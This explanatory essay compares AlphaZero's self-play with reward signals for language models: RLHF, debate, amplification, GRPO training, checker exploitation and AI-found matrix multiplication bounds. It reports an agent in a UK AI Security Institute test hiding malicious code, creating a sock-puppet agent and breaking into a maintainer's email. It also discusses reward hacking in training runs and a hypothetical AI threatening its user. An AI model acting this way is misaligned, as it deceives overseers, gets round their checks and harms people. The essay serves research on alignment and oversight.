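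He gives two reasons why this would fail. People's impressions of a position are a poor substitute for who wins. Worse, training would soon lead to strange positions that the reward model rated very highly because its training data contained nothing like them. He reports that the same happens with language models trained on ratings for too long, which can end up answering many prompts with "the the the the". Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but the language model then finds others, so they stop training early.

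Chess suggests that the conclusion of Karpathy's thought experiment is slightly too strong. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged positions with a formula that people had largely written by hand. It played better than the people who wrote the formula because it could apply it to a huge number of positions many moves ahead. A program that combines human judgment with deep search can therefore play better than humans, at least in a game where rough judgments of a position are fairly reliable.

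His point about strange positions is stronger. AlphaZero's value network also has blind spots, like those that attacks exposed in KataGo, a similar program. But if self-play reaches a position that the network misjudges, the finished game provides the correct result, and training can reduce the error. A reward model trained only on ratings has no such correction, because its own output is the reward.

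Karpathy still thinks ratings are useful, since most people can pick the best of several poems even if they couldn't write a good one. He also asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. Developers have since trained language models by checking their answers in mathematics and programming, but those checks can't be used to judge whether a joke is good.

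### Rewards measured in the world

Silver and Sutton think the world offers many more outcome signals than people have used, and they list dozens, including profit, exam results, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels. No single measurement captures what a user wants, so they suggest using a second neural network to select and combine these signals. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the network might reward the AI for improvements in heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of automatic learning.

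Under this proposal, people no longer approve each action in advance, but they correct the measure when its results disappoint them. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way managers change a target once they see employees gaming it. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the AI's goals will match the user's, and that a system acting alone for long periods leaves people fewer chances to step in. They also point out that real-world trials take time. A new drug still needs to be tested on patients, which they think may slow AI's self-improvement. Drug development therefore lacks the millions of quick trials that AlphaZero had.

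The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) suggests that a very capable AI trying to maximise measures like these might threaten to kill the user unless they exercise. He thinks letting the user adjust the reward does not solve this. If every way of combining 100 measurements rewards something dangerous, even a clever method of choosing between the combinations will choose a dangerous one.

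Byrnes accepts that fixing faulty rewards by trial and error works well today. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game collected points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Designers can fix such a fault by changing the score. He expects this to stop working once an AI can predict people's attempts to correct it and plan around them. Limiting rewards to the next hour might reduce the danger, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

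The disagreement is partly about timing. Silver and Sutton assume that people will notice a bad reward while they can still change it, and Byrnes assumes that a capable system will hide the problem. Neither side has tested its assumption on the kind of system it describes. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, and he doesn't prove that every combination of measurements is dangerous. His argument is about systems that learn nearly all their behavior from rewards. He considers today's language models less worrying in this respect because they take most of their behavior from human text.

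In the discussion below Byrnes's essay, one commenter suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before AI can become extremely capable. If so, commercial pressure would help with safety. But another commenter expects developers to fix the cases they test while failures remain in more extreme ones.

### Improvement without an outcome signal

AlphaGo Zero can also be read as a model for training without a reward from outside. In October 2017 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, pointed out that its search takes a policy and returns a better one, which the network then learns to copy. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, proposed using the same loop for other tasks:

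$$A_{k+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(A_k))$$

$A_k$ is the model after $k$ rounds of amplification and distillation. Amplifying the model means using it many times on one task, for instance by splitting a hard question into parts, having the model answer each part, and combining the answers. Distilling the result means training the model to give the combined answer directly. AlphaGo Zero amplifies its network with tree search, then trains the network on the search results to distill them.

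The loop appealed to Christiano because nobody knew how to write a reward that captures what people care about. If the model starts out nearly aligned with what people want, and thinking for longer preserves that alignment, then repeating the loop could make the model much more capable without such a reward. He wrote that tree search itself would not work, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep the system aligned with people's wishes.

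When the post reappeared in 2019, the commenter Charlie Steiner noted that every simulated game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random, so the network's predictions stay tied to real outcomes. A model that answers its own sub-questions has no equivalent check. Christiano (2019) agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable.

Errors can accumulate in amplification. If a question needs 100 sub-answers and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%. The result of a finished game would reveal an error, but amplification needs another way to detect one. Another commenter objected that the distilling step might produce an unsafe model even if the amplified answers were good. AlphaGo Zero supports Christiano's claim that search and learning can improve a policy repeatedly, but it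 had an outcome signal in every game, so it is little evidence that the loop works without one.

### Debate as a game with a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a form of self-play in which a human judge decides the winner instead of the rules of Go. Two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One side's win is the other's loss, so developers can train both by self-play.

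Irving and colleagues use Go as their main example. If AlphaZero recommends a move, only a player of about its own strength can judge it. But a second copy can show a reply, the first can answer that, and so on until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. They therefore describe AlphaZero as a case of debate in which the game's rules decide the winner instead of a judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) makes the same connection, attributing AlphaZero's superhuman strength to how easily a computer can verify who won.

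Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, suggests how much a debate could add. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict, which must take a reasonable amount of time. A judge who answers question $q$ alone gives $H(q)$. A judge who grades a proposed answer $x$ can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x\; H(q, x)$$

which means that some answer exists that the judge would approve. This corresponds to the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. With one round of objections, the form becomes

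$$\exists x\; \forall y\; H(q, x, y)$$

which means that some answer survives every possible objection $y$. If the number of turns may grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle anything in PSPACE. This is a much larger class, at least as far as anyone knows, and it includes perfect play in Go games with a limit on their length.

Counting prime numbers shows how it works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total between the numbers up to 50 and those from 51 to 100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of Alice's counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count and asks her to split it again. After at most seven splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 splits are enough. The judge never has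 to count the primes, but Bob has to know which half contains an error.

Irving and colleagues base their argument for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show when this is true. In their first test, the judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels, which the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This shows that competing debaters can select useful evidence, but a classifier looking at pixels is very different from a person weighing arguments.

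Other researchers soon questioned the comparison with board games. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that few problems come as two-player games with a winner and a loser. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where the rules determine the winner. The arithmetic of false acceptances also applies to human judges, because training on their verdicts rewards any argument that reliably fools them.

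Later work found a problem with debate that arises even when the judge makes no mistakes. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many parts that finding the flawed one takes far more computation than creating it did. An honest opponent then knows that something is wrong but can't show where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the honest side needs about as much computation as the dishonest side, if certain stability assumptions hold.

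*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other one does. It also proves that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, using only its answers to queries, needs at least a certain number of queries to find a flawed step. The new protocol matches that minimum, so researchers would have to make some assumptions about how people judge to need fewer queries.

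A correct verdict may not be enough either, because when many true arguments support the same conclusion, a debater can choose among them to influence what the judge believes about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show in a mathematical model that a debater can reveal extra information this way while still winning. Even if each round reveals very little, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small biases that persist across rounds, which would require more work from the judge.

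These results make debate more plausible as a source of training rewards, but they don't show that training with debate produces honest systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a full safety argument also needs assumptions about whether training converges, whether the models explore enough, and whether they can hide flaws in complicated arguments. KataGo's defeats give some reason for caution about convergence and exploration.

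### Christiano's warning about high scores

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and nobody would be able to stop them.

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, a Forbes Australia article on the lectures, that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that RLHF gives AI an incentive to get a high score instead of teaching it to help people. They also said that AI systems are learning to game the grading. They were criticizing human ratings, but an outcome signal has the same weakness whenever a system can score high without achieving the intended result.

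Christiano's example was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, and a project maintainer obstructed it. The agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

One incident cannot show how often agents behave like this, and it is weak evidence for a three-year forecast. But it is relevant to proposals that rely on people to correct a reward or judge a debate. AlphaZero could not change the rules of chess, but an agent with internet access can lie to its reviewers, pressure them and read their email.

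## Training experiments on language models with checked answers

Verifiable-reward training uses a checker's scores to change the language model itself, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a checker only to choose among the model's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was the first open demonstration of this training at scale, and describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two models. Most open reasoning models now rely on this kind of training, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

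### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A checker scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with an answer key, and in programming it runs tests.
3. The method compares each score with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

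The comparison in step 3 gives each answer an advantage. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the rewards in its group have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so

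$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{0.75}{0.433} \approx 1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Two terms keep the changes small. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training then maximises the average of

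$$\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping limits a correct answer's contribution in the example to $1.2 \times 1.73 \approx 2.08$, so raising its probability by more than 20% in one round adds nothing further. The other term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over a long run.

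### What AlphaZero had and this training lacks

AlphaZero started from random play, whereas DeepSeek started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words), mostly from web pages and books. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from those models.

Training experiments on language models usually don't use tree search, and those that use GRPO don't use a value estimate either. DeepSeek's researchers note that a long solution often revises its own earlier steps, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer. AlphaZero's search supplied a training target for every move, whereas a language model gets a single score for a solution thousands of words long.

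AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did, but a fixed list of problems does not get harder as a model improves. DeepSeek's reasoning tasks consisted of about 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, and 8,000 bugs to fix. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check.

The use of answer keys matters most for whether a model can surpass its supervisors, because if checking a problem requires the right answer, somebody has usually solved it already. The rules of Go, by contrast, can score a game that nobody has played before. Program tests and proof checkers are more like the rules of Go, since they can accept a solution that no supervisor knew.

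Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, see the base model as both a help and a limit. There are so many possible sequences of words that a model starting from scratch would almost never produce a correct answer to learn from. A base model produces correct answers often enough to learn from, but its attempts stay close to what its training text made likely. An attempt far from that is probably nonsense and earns no reward.

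### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied this training directly to its base model, without first showing it worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

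On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the share to 86.7%. The solutions grew longer during training, and the model more often checked its work or tried another approach. No one had given it examples of doing so, although the base model's training text contained plenty of mathematical reasoning.

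R1-Zero did far better than the average contestant, who is much weaker than the best human experts. Its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added worked examples, a reward for keeping to one language and later a reward for human preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam and had a rating of 2,029 on the programming site Codeforces, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero.

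AI systems have since moved from contest problems to proving conjectures that had been open for decades. Developers usually train these systems with several signals at once, so most controlled evidence on what checked answers contribute comes from smaller open models.

### Does the training add ability?

Yue and colleagues asked whether the training teaches a model to solve new problems, or only makes it likelier to give correct answers that the base model could already produce. They used pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, then

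$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 30% of the time, and training changes these rates to 0% and 90%. The average success rate on a single try rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show a milder version of this pattern. The figures are the percentages of problems solved from a set of competition mathematics problems.

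| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The pattern was similar in programming and in problems with pictures. Lucky guesses do not explain the base model's wider coverage. When the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics, they found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems.

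Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what this kind of training can achieve. By contrast, they report that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, raised scores at every number of tries.

The results in the paper's tables are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. On an easier set of 500 problems, the base model solved 96.2% within 256 tries, and models trained with six different algorithms solved slightly more, between 96.4% and 97.4%. The clear losses came with longer training on a fixed set of problems, which suggests that the training schedule may be partly responsible.

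### Longer training and unsolved problems

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known reply in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They report that the trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries, hides real gains. If a model gets one of eight answers to a problem right, its estimated pass@256 is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise this figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its chances on other problems. In their runs, training from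 the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised the one-try score on two harder tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Failing 256 times does not prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would still fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Their experiment on the training itself is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder tests. GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, so they used a different reward that makes the sampled wrong answers less likely.

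They then built a method that favors problems the model rarely solves. With 256 tries per problem, it raised the score on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. On the other three tests it gained at most 0.4 points, so it mostly prevented losses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also starts from the lack of a training signal on unsolved problems, and argues that training on problems in a suitable order can expand the range a model can solve.

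### Finishing, reliability and reach

A trained model can also score higher because it finishes before reaching its token limit. To separate this effect from better reasoning, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. It divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right more reliably after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries.

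When responses were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from greater reliability. Newly solved problems, minus those the trained model could no longer solve, added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four test sets.

Yang then examined 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The starting model solved 87 of these when given 56 more tries. In another 22, the trained model's advantage disappeared when Yang generated the answers again, and in nine, the two models' answers differed only in form. Only the remaining three involved physics that the starting model apparently lacked. The 20 models included ProRL's successor, whose gain on physics at its own training limit came entirely from finishing more of its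 answers.

This is strong evidence about these models, but they all started from models that already wrote long reasoning, often after distillation from a stronger model. That earlier training may have already taught them most of what they could have learned from reinforcement learning.

Studies of models' internal workings also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the final outputs but not how models internally represent errors in arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end, and others that training only strengthened.

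For models of this size, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues' account of where most of the gains come from, but not the claim that nothing new can appear. Greater reliability can also have a large effect on long tasks. On a task with 100 steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing it from about 0.003% to 37%. Training could therefore make long tasks achievable without teaching the model any step it could not already do.

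### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that some models improve even when the reward is random. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

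One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already been trained on the test problems or very similar ones. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges this possibility. Another explanation is that clipping favors answers the model was already likely to give.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the starting model matters. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it began training on more carefully selected text. They then trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the earlier version had written the answers, its score on synthetic arithmetic problems rose from 2.5% to at most 9.5%, while the later version's score rose from 13.5% to as much as 80%. Because the problems were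 synthetic, memorised test answers cannot be the whole explanation.

However, the 80% is from the best of 16 runs, and the later version's average gain was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best run also requires knowing the right answers. Random rewards can bring out an ability that a model already has, but unreliably. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the checker, unless the researchers include a random-reward comparison and test several families of models.

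### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the closest successor to AlphaZero among these systems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game in which the position is what remains to be proved and a move is a proof step in Lean. The proof checker either rejects the step or returns what is left to prove. A network suggests steps and estimates how promising a position is, and a tree search chooses among the steps.

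People have written relatively few formal proofs, so the team used a language model to turn about a million problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Lean can check a proof of any formal statement without an answer key, so even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on them before trying the original again.

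At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. But the computation took up to three days for a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People had also translated the problems into Lean beforehand.

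Translation is the weak point of this approach, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 defects in five collections of formal problems, such as statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

### Self-generated tasks

A model that writes its own problems doesn't have to run out of them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both writes and solves small programming tasks, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. Each task is to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples.

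The model earns a reward for setting tasks that are hard but possible. If it solves a task with average success $\bar r$, the reward for setting that task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task solved in two of eight tries earns a reward of 0.75, one solved in seven earns 0.125, and one that is never solved earns nothing. The tasks therefore get harder as the model improves, much as AlphaZero's opponent became stronger. This training raised the average score of a programming version of Qwen2.5-7B by 5 points on programming tests and 15 points on mathematics tests, without any problems written by people.

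Training language models on checked answers only partly resembles self-play in Go, where the goal is to beat stronger opponents. Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether the task was worth learning.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement for mathematics, with one model setting problems and another solving them. No program checks the answers, so the most common answer is treated as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%, so voting became less reliable where a reliable check mattered most.

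### From checked tasks to unchecked ones

Most work has no answer key, so it matters whether training on checked tasks also improves performance elsewhere. Yang's comparison covered 20 models trained mainly on mathematics. In the 16 whose starting models had enough room to finish their answers, reliability on problems in physics, a neighboring subject, also rose by an average of 3.2 points.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a more direct test by training copies of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, some by imitation of worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their general abilities, while those trained by imitation often got worse at tasks outside mathematics. This suggests that reinforcement learning better preserves general abilities, but most of those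 other tasks also had answers that could be scored.

DeepSeek published R1's scores before and after each stage of training, including scores on tests of open-ended conversation. The first reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model for answers that passed a correctness check and for keeping to one language. The final stage added preference rewards in its last 400 steps.

| Test | Before first stage | After first stage | Before final stage | After final stage |
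|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Checked answers raised the mathematics score by 15 points but had little effect on the conversation tests, and one of those scores fell. The preference rewards probably caused most of the later rise in conversation scores. That rise may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's format when it asked a language model to produce the preferences behind the reward. The reward therefore measured nearly the same thing as the test.

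### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

For tasks without an exact answer, developers can have a language model judge each attempt, often against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on medical and science questions. On a test of health advice, models trained with rubrics scored up to about 30% higher than models trained on a judge's single overall mark. A model judge also scores that test using rubrics, so the result is weaker evidence of whether doctors would prefer the advice.

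Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, while model judges tend to accept wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some judges even accept answers with no substance. Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as correct 80.6% of the time on average.

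Such errors do the most damage when the model in training can learn to cause them. Suppose a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, at random. The average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is then

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

For the language model judge above, $J$ is about 0.5, so if its errors were random, training would still push in the right direction, but more slowly. One experiment reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. The formula does not guarantee that training will push in the right direction when the errors follow a pattern, because a model that finds the pattern can raise $\rho^+$ toward 1.

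### Checker exploitation during training

Gupta and Joshi collect many cases in which training found such patterns.

| Checker and its flaw | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Answer checker that researchers altered to accept answers containing "python" | real accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw |
| Language model judge that approves stock openings | 94% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
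| Yes-or-no model judge | 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers |
| Evaluation code that the model could overwrite | exploits in 99.9% of attempts and real success of 1.2% |
| Program tests with gaps | training score inflated by about 8 points, accuracy on new problems almost unchanged |

Models don't always learn to exploit flawed checks. In another set of experiments, where the model could overwrite the test code, exploitation became established in two of eight cases without special preparation, though it peaked at 80–90% of attempts. A planted error that worked only half the time was not exploited either, because it gave the model too little advantage. Most of these rates come from experiments designed to study exploitation, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary training.

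DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long runs. When it needed preference rewards, it limited their use to 400 training steps. The limit reduces the harm from exploitation, but it also rules out using these rewards for the kind of long training that made AlphaZero strong.

Better judges can help too. In one comparison, a judge that only output a score resisted exploitation, while one that wrote out its reasoning did not. In another, training with a 4-billion-parameter judge stalled at a reward of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a judge with 30 billion. Zhao and colleagues discovered the stock-opening problem in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They trained a new judge on 20,000 examples of such openings marked as wrong, and it then accepted almost none. Gupta and Joshi caution that researchers have tested most remedies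 against only one kind of error.

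## Observed results with and without a reliable checker

By late 2026, developers were using language models to prove theorems, write production software and advise people. Lean can check a complete proof, but software tests cover only part of what a programmer wants, and there is no agreed test for advice.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

Mathematicians describe how hard it is to multiply large matrices with a single number, the exponent $\omega$. The best possible method multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{\omega}$ operations. The school method shows that $\omega$ is at most 3. A method that multiplies $k \times k$ matrices of blocks with $r$ multiplications shows that

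$$\omega \le \frac{\log r}{\log k}$$

Strassen's method multiplies n×n matrices with an exponent of 2.807, and AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices give 2.792. The product has $n^2$ entries, so the lowest possible exponent, $\omega$, is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to equal 2.

For about 40 years, every improvement to the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent came from the laser method, which had reached 2.371339 by 2025. The method turns finding a better bound into an optimization problem in which any set of numbers that meets certain constraints proves a bound. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered the bound to 2.371177. The researchers used a version of the problem with about 7 million adjustable numbers, up from 25,000. AlphaEvolve then rewrote their optimization program,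 and its changes account for about 40% of the gain. Ignoring constant factors, the new bound saves about 0.2% of the operations for matrices with a million rows.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator could score any solution to this optimization problem, but it could not score a different kind of proof. The researchers wrote that larger gains would probably need new mathematical ideas.

An unreleased OpenAI language model supplied such ideas within two months. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, dates a bound below 2.258 to late September and the bound of 9/4, or 2.25, to October 2. For matrices with a million rows, again ignoring constants, the 9/4 bound means about a fifth as many operations as the August record. OpenAI released the proof on October 6 among 722 manuscripts, along with a Lean-checked version, according to *Open No More* (2026), a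 post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

### How polynomials led to 9/4

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain the proof, which starts from the fact that polynomials are cheap to multiply. A simplified version goes as follows:

1. Multiplying a polynomial with $a$ coefficients by one with $b$ takes only $a+b-1$ multiplications. The computer multiplies their values at that many points and works out the product from the results. For two polynomials with five coefficients each, this takes 9 multiplications instead of 25.
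2. Take many such products that share the same first polynomial. A method for two products whose second polynomials have length 5 can be converted into a method for one of length 6 and one of length 4. Further trades of this kind move almost every length to either 1 or 7. The average stays at 5, so two-thirds end at 7 and one-third at 1.
3. A product of length 1 multiplies five numbers by a single number, which is already a small matrix product. A product of length 7 can do the work of three of these. Each original product therefore yields $g = \frac{2}{3} \times 3 + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{7}{3}$ small matrix products on average.
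4. Combining these into large square matrix products gives a bound on $\omega$.

$$\omega \le \frac{3\log(2a-1)}{\log(a g)} = \frac{3\log 9}{\log(35/3)} \approx 2.68$$

Some of the conversions are only approximate, but the error can be made arbitrarily small and does not affect the exponent. Even this simple combination beats Strassen's method. The full proof uses the same ingredients more efficiently to reach 9/4, and Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of these ingredients can go lower.

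Other researchers also rewrote the proof. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an independent account on October 27, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) followed on November 9. OpenAI's October proof covered complex numbers, and both Amanov and colleagues and Doğan and colleagues extended it to every field (a number system with division). Although no person found this proof, experts understood and extended it within weeks.

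OpenAI's general model overtook AlphaEvolve, a search built around one evaluator. AlphaEvolve had improved numbers inside a framework that people chose, while OpenAI's model replaced the framework. Outsiders can learn little from this comparison about which training signals matter, because they cannot inspect the unreleased model or separate the effects of its training.

Checkers may also have played different roles in the two cases. AlphaEvolve's evaluator guides every round of its search. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of ten earlier results, from August. The model found the arguments, using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model translated each argument into Lean only after that. By that account, Lean confirmed arguments that were already finished.

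### The matching lower bound

In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls thinking that 2.37117 was too ugly to be the true exponent of matrix multiplication, but that 2.25 was pretty enough. He would have taken a few weeks without improvement as a sign that 2.25 was optimal, and it had not occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

OpenAI posted a proof on November 24, which Maier describes as an argument by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate argument shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so no such method exists.

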